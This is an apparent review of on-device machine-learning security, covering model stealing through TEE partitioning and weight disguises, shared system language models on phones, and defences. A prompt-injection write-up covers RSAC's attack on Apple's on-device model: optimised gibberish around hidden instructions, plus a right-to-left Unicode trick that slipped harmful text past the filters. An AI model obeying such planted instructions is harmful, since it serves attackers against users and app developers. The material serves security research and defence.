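The attacks on real apps were easiest when researchers could read the model file, so developers have a reason to hide it. Encryption protects only the stored file, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can also hide the model while it runs. The main aim is to prevent theft, and about half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed address this problem.

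The experiments below cover two attacks. In *model stealing*, the attacker builds a working copy of a model without paying to train one. In *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a particular example, such as a patient's photograph, was in the training data. Hiding the whole model in a TEE makes both attacks much harder but is slow. Hiding only part of the model is faster but protects it poorly when the base model is public.

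### Why a public base model weakens secrecy

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from −0.20 to −0.21, and the company hides the new value in the TEE. An attacker who has downloaded the base model can guess −0.20 and be off by only 0.01. The attacker still doesn't know the exact weight, but the guess works almost as well.

Changing a few weights instead of hiding them has the same problem. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes NNSplitter, which alters about 0.002% of a model's weights and keeps the correct values in the TEE. In MobileNetV2, that would be about 47 weights. An attacker with the public model can look for weights that are far from their public values and restore those values.

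### Why designers split the model

The TEEs in these studies can't use the graphics processor (GPU), which does a neural network's arithmetic much faster. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran three image models on a desktop computer. The models processed 1.6 to 7.7 pictures per second when run entirely inside a TEE, compared with 103 to 495 on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues consider 30 per second the minimum for a real-time service.

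The other limit is secure memory, of which TEEs on small devices often have no more than 128 megabytes. MobileNetV2's 9.4 megabytes of weights would fit easily, but a language model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. According to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), keeping a language model's weights in TEE memory on a phone makes the model faster but uses memory inefficiently.

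Designers therefore split the model. The TEE runs the part they consider private, and the GPU or the phone's ordinary processor runs the rest in normal memory, where an attacker who controls the phone can read it.

### Filling the gaps with public weights

Zhang and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) tested five ways of splitting a model. They trained 12 private models from public weights, one for each combination of three image architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four image datasets.

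The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture and copies the visible private weights into it, keeping the public weights where the private ones are hidden. The attacker then queries the protected model with pictures, fewer than 1% as many as its training set contains, and trains the copy on the outputs. These outputs give only the predicted category, without scores.

The table gives averages over the 12 models, calculated from the paper's results. Random guessing would get membership right 50% of the time.

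| What the TEE holds | Scheme | Accuracy of stolen copy | Membership guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 84% | 70% |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 78% | 64% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 79% | 67% |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 76% | 62% |
| A random 20% of layers | SOTER | 73% | 58% |
| Steps without weights, with the other layers disguised | ShadowNet | 78% | 70% |
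| Everything | – | 24% | 50% |

All five schemes left the model almost as easy to steal as an unprotected one. With ShadowNet, the attacker could use the public model to recover 95% of the disguised weights.

The attacker in the last row also started from the public model, so the table shows how much the visible private weights help, but not how much it helps to fill in the hidden weights with public ones. On the latter, Zhang and colleagues point to the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers, which had found their own schemes effective against attackers without a public model.

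Hiding more of the model improved security. But to reduce model stealing to the level of a fully hidden model, the four schemes with adjustable settings had to do an average of 82% to 95% of the arithmetic inside the TEE, which removes most of the benefit of splitting the model. The required share was also hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last layers of AlexNet, the share was 39% for two of the image datasets and 100% for the other two.

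### TEESlice: deciding what to hide before training

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to developers fine-tuning the whole model on private data, which changes weights throughout it, before choosing which weights to hide. Feature extraction avoids this problem because the frozen layers are already public. In the cat-and-dog model, only the 1,281 new weights are private, so a TEE would need to hold only those.

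TEESlice, the proposed alternative, applies this idea to more than the last layer. The developer leaves a public model unchanged and adds small private layers, called slices, that connect its layers. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the public layer it feeds into. Training starts with many slices, and the program repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. On the phone, the slices would run in the TEE and most of the public model on the GPU.

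The TEE also has to hide the data that it sends to the GPU, so it adds a random number to each value and later subtracts that number's effect from the result. Suppose a public layer multiplies its input by 3, the private input is 5 and the random number is 40. The GPU receives 45 and returns 135. The TEE has already computed 3 × 40 = 120, so it subtracts 120 from 135 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5.

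This is safe only if the TEE uses each random number once. If it reuses 40 for another input and the GPU receives 47, an attacker can tell that the two private inputs differ by 2. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that systems are vulnerable if they speed up this step with a fixed set of precomputed secrets.

Copies stolen from models protected by TEESlice were 29% accurate on average, compared with 24% for copies of fully hidden models, and membership inference against TEESlice was no better than guessing. The researchers found no significant difference between TEESlice and hiding the whole model, even when the attacker could make up to 30,000 queries. Neither defence prevents an attacker from training a copy on enough of the model's answers.

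The TEE did 4.95% of the arithmetic on average, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a tenfold reduction compared with other schemes. That is fair for model stealing. But hiding the last layers in the TEE was enough to stop membership inference, and the TEE then did 16.5% of the arithmetic, only about three times as much.

TEESlice processed 41 to 86 pictures per second, on average 18 times as many as a TEE running the whole model. The GPU took only 3% of the running time, and the rest was spent on work inside the TEE and on moving data in and out of it. Accuracy hardly changed for most models, although ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, fell from 79.9% to 76.8%.

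An extended version of the paper, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), applies the design to large language models with LoRA. LoRA suits the design well because it keeps everything learned from private data in small corrections called adapters. Keeping all the adapters in the TEE can still be slow, because data has to move back and forth. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore hides only the adapters that would help a thief most. The developer must again judge which privately trained weights are safe to expose.

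TEESlice hides the private weights but not the base model, which runs unprotected on the GPU. An attacker who wants to fool the app can therefore see which public model to compute adversarial examples on. How well these examples would work depends on how much the private slices change the base model's features.

### ArrowMatch: recognising disguised weights by their direction

Some schemes also run the privately trained layers on the GPU, but disguise their weights first. A layer's weights form a grid, and each column can be treated as a vector, with a length and a direction. A typical disguise multiplies each column by a secret number and shuffles the columns. The GPU calculates with the disguised grid, and the TEE then undoes the scaling and shuffling in the result, which takes little computation.

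Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found a flaw in this approach. Scaling changes an arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the grid, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction either, so each disguised column still points almost the same way as the public column it came from. Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches the columns by direction.

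Suppose the public layer has three columns, A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and C = (−2, 1). Fine-tuning changes them slightly, to (3.1, 1.0), (0.9, 3.0) and (−2.0, 1.1). The company multiplies these by 2, 0.5 and 3, then shuffles them. The attacker compares each disguised column with each public one, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction):

| Disguised column | Public A | Public B | Public C |
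|---|---|---|---|
| (−6.0, 3.3) | −0.68 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| (6.2, 2.0) | 1.00 | 0.59 | −0.71 |
| (0.45, 1.5) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The matches are C, A and B. The attacker undoes the scaling by shrinking (6.2, 2.0) to the length of A, which gives about (3.01, 0.97), close to the private (3.1, 1.0). A little training on the protected model's answers then corrects the lengths.

Real columns are easier to tell apart because they contain hundreds of numbers. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. The average distance between a private column and its public original was 0.0006, while the distance to the next closest public column was 0.80.

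They tested ArrowMatch on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT2-XL and on an image model, ViT. Each model had five different disguises, including those of SOTER and ShadowNet. In the models for which they report the matching separately, ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right place. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copies on three of the 12 tasks, as a range over the five disguises:

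| Model and task | No protection | ArrowMatch | Disguised weights without matching | Model fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, positive or negative text | 95% | 95% | 49–51% | 67% |
| BERT, positive or negative text | 92% | 90–92% | 49–52% | 55% |
| ViT, 101 kinds of food | 91% | 82–86% | 1–2% | 36% |

The column for disguised weights without matching is the control that the experiment on split models lacked. An attacker who trained a copy directly from the disguised weights did no better than guessing, but the disguise gave almost no protection once the attacker compared the same weights with the public base model. ArrowMatch worked about equally well on models fine-tuned with LoRA.

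### What ArrowMatch needs

ArrowMatch requires the attacker to know which public model the private one came from and be able to download it, so it doesn't apply to a model that a company trained from scratch. The attacker also needs enough control of the device to read the disguised weights outside the TEE, and the model's answers to a set of examples less than 1% the size of its training set.

The disguise must also preserve the columns' directions. The GroupCover scheme mixes the columns together, which changes their directions, but undoing this takes much more computation in the TEE. Another scheme, TSQP, trains the private model to be less like the public one. This gave little protection, because moving the weights further from the public model's would have made the private model less accurate. Fine-tuning is worthwhile because of the knowledge in the base model, so a company can't discard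 much of it to hide where the model came from.

### A repair and its failure

Wang, Dong and colleagues also proposed a new disguise, ArrowCloak. After scaling each column, it adds a different multiple of one secret arrow *v*, then shuffles the columns. For a private column *w*, the disguised column is

*p* × *w* + *q* × *v*

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ between columns. The added arrow changes the direction, so ArrowMatch can no longer find the right public column. With ArrowCloak, the stolen copies were on average only 1.1 times as accurate as those of a fully hidden model, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier disguise on each task. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE.

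A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Every column contains some multiple of the same arrow, so a standard calculation on the whole grid can find its direction. The attacker removes that direction from each column and matches what remains with the public columns. A BERT column has 768 numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly all the information needed for a match.

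This attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns in all six tests. The copied classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack works without any answers from the protected model.

Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. To support this claim, they needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, they only rewrote ArrowCloak in a form similar to that problem.

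Using more secret vectors improves the protection somewhat. With 512 of them, Liu and colleagues still matched 99.98% of BERT's columns, but their copy agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a task with two possible answers. The copy was therefore useless, though the correct matches might still help a better attack. Each extra vector also adds computation inside the TEE.

*LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes another disguise that also builds its masks from a limited number of components. They report that it reduced model stealing to about the level of a fully hidden model and made the protected model 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes existing disguises as either slow or insecure.

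### Phones and released apps

Both *No Privacy Left Outside* and *Game of Arrows* measured speed on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor, an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card and Intel's SGX, a type of TEE. Many phones instead have Arm's TrustZone, the type *TZ-LLM* is designed for. Matching weights should work the same way on a phone, because it is only arithmetic on numbers the attacker can read. The speeds may differ, since they depend on the speed of the TEE and of moving data in and out of it.

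Neither paper names a released app that splits or disguises its model in this way. Zhang and colleagues examined 24 Android apps, the three most downloaded for each of eight tasks, but only to see what the apps show their users. All 24 displayed a category without the model's confidence. This supports the assumption that an attacker sees only the top answer, but it doesn't show that any of the apps ran its model in a TEE.

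## Disclosed flaws in models that many apps use at once

Apple and Google now build a language model into the operating systems of their newer phones, and apps can send text to it without containing a model themselves. This is the strongest form of sharing, because all the apps on a phone that use the built-in model use the same weights. A survey that unpacks apps and looks for model files would miss it.

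### How apps use the system's model

With iOS 26 in September 2025, Apple opened the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to other developers. Apple (2025) named SmartGym, Stoic and VLLO among the apps that used it. Developers control the model mostly by writing instructions, but they can also give it *tools*, functions it can call to fetch or save data. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) demonstrates both with a crafts app, in which the model follows instructions to analyse photos of origami and a tool saves the colours and materials to the user's journal.

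Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano, which Google (2026) says is available on over 140 million devices. It runs in AICore, an Android system service. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, apps can send it their own prompts or use ready-made functions, such as summarising and proofreading. In *Gemini Nano on device*, Google employees Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) explain that apps share the model because it takes up 3 to 4 gigabytes, and few developers could justify such a large download for their own app.

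Apps on different phones may still use different models. Google lists the Xiaomi 15 as running nano-v2, the Pixel 10 nano-v3 and the Pixel 11 nano-v4. A prompt attack that works against an app on one of these phones might fail against the same app on another.

### Adapters

For iOS 26, Apple also let developers adjust how the model behaves in one app by training a LoRA adapter, which leaves the base weights unchanged. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes and works with only one version of the system model.

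Apple no longer supports adapters as of iOS 27, according to a reply in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. Apps that use Apple's model on iOS 27 can therefore differ in their instructions and tools, but not in the model's weights.

Google itself trains adapters for Gemini Nano. Google (2025) describes adding them to functions such as summarising, so that each function works equally well on different versions of the model. Two apps that call the same function on the same phone therefore share both the base model and the adapter.

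### How a packed copy differs

A developer who wants more control can put a copy of an open model, such as Google's Gemma 4, in the app, then retrain any of its weights and decide when to replace it. But the copy doesn't come with the system's safety checks. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes filters in AICore that check both the input and the output, and the developer would have to provide any such filters separately. An attacker may also be able to extract the weights from the app.

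Apple also supports packed models. Apple (2026) introduced Core AI for developers who supply their own models. In iOS 27, the framework that gives apps access to Apple's model can also run other models, so an app that uses it doesn't necessarily use Apple's weights.

A packed model and a system model can also be related. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that the two versions of Nano 4 are based on the open models Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) tells developers that code written for Gemma 4 will also work on phones with Nano 4. An attacker could develop adversarial prompts on Gemma 4 and try them on Nano 4, although there is less evidence for prompts transferring between related models than for altered pictures. Whether the prompts worked would depend on how much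 Google changed the weights.

### The attack on Apple's model

The research lab of RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, found a way to make Apple's on-device model produce text an attacker chooses. It published a general account, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, and a technical one, *Rotten Apples*.

The attack is a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Suppose an app uses Apple's model to summarise web pages. The attacker hides instructions on a page, the app passes the page to the model, and the model follows them instead of the app's instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone, because emails and web pages often come from strangers, unlike the photos that users take for an image app.

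RSAC combined two techniques. The first, called Neural Exec, surrounds the attacker's instruction with text that looks like gibberish. A computer search optimises this text to make the model obey the instruction, and the attacker can change the instruction without repeating the search. The second gets past the filters that RSAC believes Apple applies to the model's input and output. It uses a Unicode feature meant for right-to-left scripts such as Arabic, so harmful text looks normal on screen but the filters don't recognise it.

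For each test, the researchers randomly chose a task for the model (such as changing a text to American spelling), a harmful or offensive sentence for it to produce, and a paragraph from Wikipedia to surround the attack. They sent the combined text to Apple's model through the operating system. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 67% to 83%.

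The random tasks represent different apps' instructions. RSAC appears to have used the same gibberish throughout, so the result is some evidence that one attack can work on many apps that share a model.

However, RSAC called the model directly and didn't attack any real apps. A real app might cut the page short or check the answer before showing it. RSAC also didn't compare the optimised text with a simple request to ignore the earlier instructions, so it isn't clear how much the optimised text helped.

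A test counted as a success if the model produced the chosen sentence. RSAC warns that an attacker might also access health data in SmartGym or family videos in VLLO, but did not test this in its experiment. According to the technical account, the harm depends on which data and functions the developer has let the model use, and on the app's defences. An attacker can use a model that only writes summaries to mislead the reader, but could do more damage with a model that has a tool for sending messages.

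RSAC writes that, as far as it knows, users and apps can't read the model's weights directly. But Apple's adapter toolkit included files of the base model so that developers could train adapters. This training requires computing gradients through the frozen base model, so these developers had something close to white-box access to a version of it. RSAC doesn't say which model it used to optimise its text.

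### Which apps and users were exposed

RSAC estimates that from 100,000 to more than 1 million people were using apps that could expose them to the attack. It counted the App Store reviews of the apps that Apple had named by September 2025, assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review, and estimated how many downloads were recent enough to include the AI features.

Under this assumption, an app with 5,000 reviews would have between 100,000 and 1 million downloads. Uncertainty about how many people write reviews is therefore enough to explain the tenfold range. The estimate leaves out apps that Apple didn't name, but it may include many people who were never at risk. For example, if a fitness app sends the model only the user's own workout records, a stranger has no obvious way to insert a prompt.

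RSAC also estimates that consumers had at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence in December 2025. The attack might eventually have reached that many devices, but most of their owners may not yet have used any app that called the model. RSAC says it has seen no evidence that attackers used the method, but it doesn't describe how it searched for such evidence.

### Did the repair work?

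RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. RSAC says Apple then hardened the affected systems and released the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Both updates came out on 24 March 2026, 160 days after the report.

Neither of RSAC's accounts mentions repeating the 100 tests on an updated device. Apple reviewed the technical account before publication and could have corrected the claim of a repair, but that review is much weaker evidence than an independent test. Press coverage adds little, and SecurityWeek attributes the news of the repair to RSAC.

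Apple's security notes don't confirm the repair either. *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) and *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) list dozens of faults, but neither credits RSAC or mentions the language model. Apple may still have made the repair, since the notes deal mainly with faults in ordinary code.

According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, 26.4 brought a new on-device model that followed instructions better, along with safety filters that blocked harmless content less often. RSAC's gibberish might have stopped working only because the weights had changed. If so, an attacker could repeat the search on the new model.

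The remaining risk also depends on which half of the attack Apple stopped. If the filters now catch the Unicode trick but the model still follows the hidden instruction, an attacker could make it produce any text that the filters allow. That could include a false statement that a payment has been approved, since it contains nothing offensive. To find out which half Apple stopped, researchers would have to test the two techniques separately and optimise new text for the new model. They would have to do this again for iOS 27, for which Apple says it rebuilt the model from the ground up.

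### One repair or many

The way a repair reaches users depends on who supplies the model:

| Where the model is | Who repairs it | How the repair reaches the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's operating system | Apple | System update |
| Android's AICore service | Google | Model update through AICore |
| A library that packs its model into each app | The library's supplier | New library version, then an update to each app |
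| The app's own packed copy | Each developer | Update to the app or its downloaded model file |

The third row covers older libraries such as Google Mobile Vision, which supplied most of the models in two of the app-store surveys. Google could fix such a model once, but every developer using it would still have to release an app update with the fixed version.

With a system model, one update can protect every app on a phone, including apps whose developers have never heard of the flaw. Users who don't install the update remain exposed in all of those apps. RSAC says users could do little else to protect themselves, except avoid apps that use the model and have access to sensitive data.

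A central update can also disrupt apps that worked before. Apple tells developers to retest their prompts after each model change and, if necessary, keep different prompts for different versions. Apple's toolkit page lists no separate version for the model introduced in 26.4, so it isn't clear how older adapters fit the new weights or whether apps that used them received the full fix.

On Android, AICore updates Gemini Nano, so developers don't have to. According to jetstream.blog, it does this in the background and keeps the old version for up to three days in case it has to switch back. This could be faster than waiting for users to install a system update. But Google would have to repair every affected version of Nano still in use, and might also have to retrain its own adapters.

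Copies packed inside apps take more work to fix. A developer first has to learn that the base model has a flaw and that the app's model comes from it. If the flaw is in the weights, the developer then needs a corrected base model and has to repeat any fine-tuning and conversion before testing and releasing the result. Google's "Play for On-Device AI" service can help with the release. MSPoweruser's *Here Are Google's Top 3 AI Announcements for Android* describes how it handles downloads and versioning for developers' own models. If the developer does nothing, the flawed copy stays in the app even on a fully updated phone.

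Apple released its update 160 days after RSAC's report. That is the only measured repair time here, and there is no comparable figure for packed models. Central repair clearly requires fewer people to act, but one case is not enough to show that it is usually faster.

### Other disclosures and known harm

Companies also disclose flaws in the code that runs models. Apple's notes for iOS 26.4 include a memory error in Vision, its shared framework for analysing images, that could make an app crash when it opened a malicious file. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* lists another in the Apple Neural Engine, which speeds up AI calculations. Such a flaw can affect many apps, but because it is in the code, it doesn't pass from a base model to its descendants, and engineers can usually fix it without changing any weights.

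The closest earlier case is the quantisation backdoor that Ma and colleagues reported to Google's TFLite team, but they had planted it in their own models. The attacks that Huang, Zheng and colleagues list in their survey of on-device AI also come from research papers. None of these sources describes a second disclosed flaw in a system model that many apps share, or identifies anyone harmed by such a flaw.

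This is weak evidence that no such harm has happened. The victim of a prompt injection might see only a misleading summary and never learn that someone had caused it. The public record is also incomplete, since anyone counting flaws from Apple's security notes for 26.4 would have missed the RSAC case.

RSAC's disclosure shows that an attack is possible on one version of Apple's model. A single disclosure doesn't establish how common such flaws are, because researchers choose prominent targets and rarely publish attacks that fail. To learn whether system models are safer than models packed into apps, researchers would have to run the same attacks on both, with and without the system's filters.

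## Tests of countermeasures

An attacker exploiting a shared base model usually finds out which base an app uses, then computes an input that fools the app. An attacker can also replace the model with an altered one, and a known flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. Researchers have tested defences at these four points very unevenly. Many papers measure how well a disguise hides a model, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no papers on defences against adversarial attacks.

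### Hiding the base model: disguised files

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, tried to make a TFLite model unreadable without changing its answers. Their program makes five changes:

- It gives every layer a random name, so "Conv2D", which marks a convolution, might become "Tozwyu".
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled code of a custom TFLite library.
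- It writes false sizes for the layers' outputs.
- It adds connections between layers that the library ignores.
- It adds extra layers that have no effect on the answer.

The researchers tested the program on ten models, two from Android apps and eight from TensorFlow Hub. On 1,000 random inputs, each disguised model gave exactly the same outputs as the original. Three conversion programs could each read nine or ten of the original models but none of the disguised ones. Huang and Chen's method for finding a model's base on TensorFlow Hub correctly matched eight of the original models but none of the disguised ones.

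Hiding only the weights cut the number of matches from eight to two. With any other single change, the method still found all eight. Renaming the layers therefore gives little protection if an attacker can still compare the weights.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the fake layers and connections change a network's layout, on a scale where 1 means no change. With 30 of each, MobileNet scored 0.51 against its own original, lower than the 0.67 it scored against SqueezeNet, a different network. The disguise was much less effective on MiDaS, a larger model, which still scored 0.92.

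The average over the ten models was 0.67 with 30 fake layers and 0.74 with 20. Running time rose by only about 1%. With 30 fake layers, average memory use rose from 62.2 to 81.9 megabytes, or about 32%. The survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues lists the 0.67 with a memory increase of about 20%, which is the figure for 20 fake layers. The app also gets bigger because the custom library needs separate code for each renamed layer. The increase was 9.3 megabytes for MobileNet, which nearly doubles the space the model takes up, and 59.8 megabytes for MiDaS.

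Zhou and colleagues report that standard attack programs couldn't compute adversarial examples on the disguised models. This tests whether the programs can read the model file. The models are no harder to fool, because a disguised model gives the same answers as the original, and any picture that fooled the original still fools it. Tests that compare behaviour, such as ModelDiff, should also still work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop attacks that only query the model.

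### How researchers undid the disguise

The phone has to use the real weights at some point to get the right answer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, a paper with several of the same authors, wrote a program that watches the custom library while it runs and records the weights as they load. The program also changes what each layer does, to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the layer is fake. The paper's abstract reports that the program recovered 98.76% of the weights and told real layers from fake ones 99.89% of the time. (The introduction gives 100% and 99.87%.)

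Their replacement, also called DynaMO, changes layers in pairs. A simple version would multiply one layer's weights by 4 and divide a later layer's by 4. The final answer stays the same, but neither layer uses its original weights, so an attacker who watches the library sees only the altered ones. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, the replacement reduced the share of weights the program could recover from 98.76% to 52.52% and increased memory use by 28.1%.

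Half of the weights may still be enough to identify a public base model, because a few identical layers are already strong evidence. Multiplying weights by a constant also leaves their direction unchanged, and ArrowMatch relied on that direction. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* describes a later attack on disguised language models that scored 1.45 times as high as an attack without access to the weights, compared with 1.46 times for an attack with full access to the real weights. An attacker who has the public base model might be able to undo part of DynaMO's disguise in a similar way.

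Another approach is to remove the model file. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) describes a program that turns a model into ordinary code, which leaves no .tflite file to find. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps a file only for the layout of the layers and puts the weights in the library's code.

Attackers can also turn code back into a model. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to recognise what each piece of compiled code does, and recovered the weights by observing the code as it ran. They rebuilt 88 full-precision models almost exactly. Eight quantised models were harder to rebuild, and the copies had an average accuracy of 72%, which may still be enough to reveal which base model a copy came from. All 96 models came from two standard compilers, TVM and GLOW, so the result is only indirect evidence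 about the two schemes above.

### Encryption and its limits

An encrypted model is still exposed in memory while the app runs it. According to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android service that checks images for sensitive content, copying a model from memory requires full control of the phone. Attackers can use their own phones for this. The same method works on a model that an app downloads and never saves. The researchers didn't need it for SafetyCore because they found the model by searching the stored files.

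In practice, memory extraction fails fairly often. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried an existing extraction method on several apps with encrypted models and failed to get a usable copy of nearly half of the models. Some apps used decryption functions that the method didn't recognise. In other cases it extracted the model without the description of its inputs and outputs, so the researchers wrote a tracing program to recover it. Encryption therefore slows an attacker down and sometimes stops an automated tool, but a patient person can often get around it. Running the model in a TEE protects it better than encryption but is slower and uses more memory.

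*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) suggests several further measures without testing them, including encrypting the file that lists the model's categories and checking that the user has a valid licence. Some of Huang and Chen's attacks failed because an app had no such file, so hiding the categories could help a little. An attacker can still work out the categories by running the model on pictures of known things.

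Each of these measures protects only one copy of a model. If 19 apps contain the same image filter and 18 of them disguise it, an attacker can take it from the 19th. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) makes this point about related models on different devices, and calls existing protections impractical against adversarial attacks that start from one exposed model. A public base model is even more exposed, because an attacker can get it without breaking into any app.

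### Making related models less alike

Hong and colleagues also tried to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples from a company's phone model to its server model. Their defence, *similarity-unpairing*, retrains the phone model to keep its predictions but change its gradients, because transfer depends on how similar the two models' gradients are.

In training, the phone model minimises

classification error + *λ* × gradient similarity

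where the similarity is 1 if the two models' gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The constant *λ* sets how much weight the similarity gets. On CIFAR-10, a *λ* of 1 reduced the relative fooling rate under the stronger direct attack from 1.00 to 0.09, while accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. The choice of *λ* matters a lot. At 0.1 the rate stayed at 1.00, and at 10 accuracy dropped to 72% while the rate rose again to 0.86.

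That test used a full-size model, which would be too large for a phone. The table shows the results after Hong and colleagues made a smaller version and then retrained it. Each cell gives the value without the defence, then with it. The last two columns are for the attack that refines pictures by querying the server.

| Phone model | Accuracy | Relative fooling rate | Queries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
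| CIFAR-10, 8-bit copy | 91% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.31 | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% |
| CIFAR-10, pruned copy | 88% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.46 | 20 → 881 | 100% → 81% |
| ImageNet, 8-bit copy | 76% → 73% | 1.00 → 0.91 | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% |
| ImageNet, pruned copy | 73% → 74% | 1.00 → 0.99 | 12 → 64 | 100% → 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 trained to imitate the server | 88% → 84% | 0.70 → 0.37 | 752 → 2,337 | 85% → 43% |
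| CIFAR-10, NASNet trained to imitate the server | 82% → 88% | 0.40 → 0.41 | 1,714 → 1,114 | 62% → 78% |

The defence worked well for compressed copies on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet it forced the attacker to use more queries but hardly reduced the attack's success. With NASNet it made the phone model more accurate but also more useful to the attacker. Hong and colleagues think that longer training or larger steps would improve the ImageNet results. The order of the two operations also matters, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 68% when they changed the gradients first and quantised afterwards.

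An app developer could use the same training to move a model away from its public base. The developer has the base model and can easily compute the gradients. Hong and colleagues tested only pairs of server and phone models from one company, so the results may not carry over to apps that share a base model. The method also has to change the reused layers, which rules out feature extraction, and a small developer may not have enough pictures to retrain those layers safely. An attacker who extracts the app's own model can still use it to compute adversarial examples.

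### Robust models and voting

Developers can also make the model itself harder to fool through *adversarial training*, in which they compute adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Hong and colleagues tried this on their server model before making the smaller versions. It reduced accuracy by 10–20%, far more than similarity-unpairing did on CIFAR-10.

The robust server model resisted query attacks better than an ordinary model. When the attacker had a quantised or pruned copy, the attack succeeded on 53–64% of pictures and needed about 1,500 to 1,900 queries. Against an ordinary model on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on nearly every picture with fewer than 20 queries. The relative fooling rate, however, stayed at 0.8 to 1.0. A high rate does not necessarily mean that the defence failed, because the rate compares two drops in accuracy, and a robust model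 loses less accuracy under either attack. At a rate of 1.0, the copy is as useful to the attacker as the server model itself, but both may be of little use.

Hong and colleagues made the smaller versions for the same task, so their experiment does not show how much robustness remains when an app developer retrains a robust base model for a new task. Huang and Chen conclude that developers need more robust fine-tuned models, but they tested attacks and not this remedy. If the developer freezes the base model, adversarial training can adjust only the new classifier, which receives features that the attacker has already disturbed.

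Huang and Chen also proposed, but didn't test, that an app use several models with different ancestors and combine their outputs by majority vote. Suppose an altered picture fools a MobileNet descendant 90% of the time and each of two unrelated models 10% of the time. If the three models fail independently, the picture fools a majority of them only about 17% of the time. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because adversarial examples often transfer between unrelated models trained on the same pictures, and an attacker who extracts all three models can look for a picture that fools them all. The app would also have to store and run three models.

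### Detecting a replaced model

A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since. Google Play and Apple's App Store both require developers to sign their apps, and the signature covers files packed inside the app, including any model. Someone who swaps the model therefore has to sign the app again with a different key, and the phone won't accept the result as an update to the original app. The signature doesn't cover a model that the app downloads after installation, so the developer has to add a separate check.

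The publisher of a base model can sign it, though very few publishers on Hugging Face did in 2022. The signature stops being valid when an app developer retrains, quantises or converts the model, because each of these steps changes the file. The developer can check the signature on the download and then sign the finished app, but users have to trust the developer for everything done between those two steps. A signature also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original model.

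Some protections tie the app and the model to each other. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe MMGuard, by Hua and colleagues, which packs the weights so that only a key derived from the app's signature can restore them. This makes a stolen model useless in another app. When the original app starts, it also computes the model file's checksum and stops if the result is wrong, so it does not run with an altered model. Hua and colleagues automatically protected 37 of 43 real apps. The checks added an average of 449 milliseconds to the loading time, an increase of 50–69%.

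MMGuard's checks run on the phone, so an attacker with full control of it can change their code. They are more useful for protecting an ordinary user from a tampered model than for keeping the model secret from the phone's owner.

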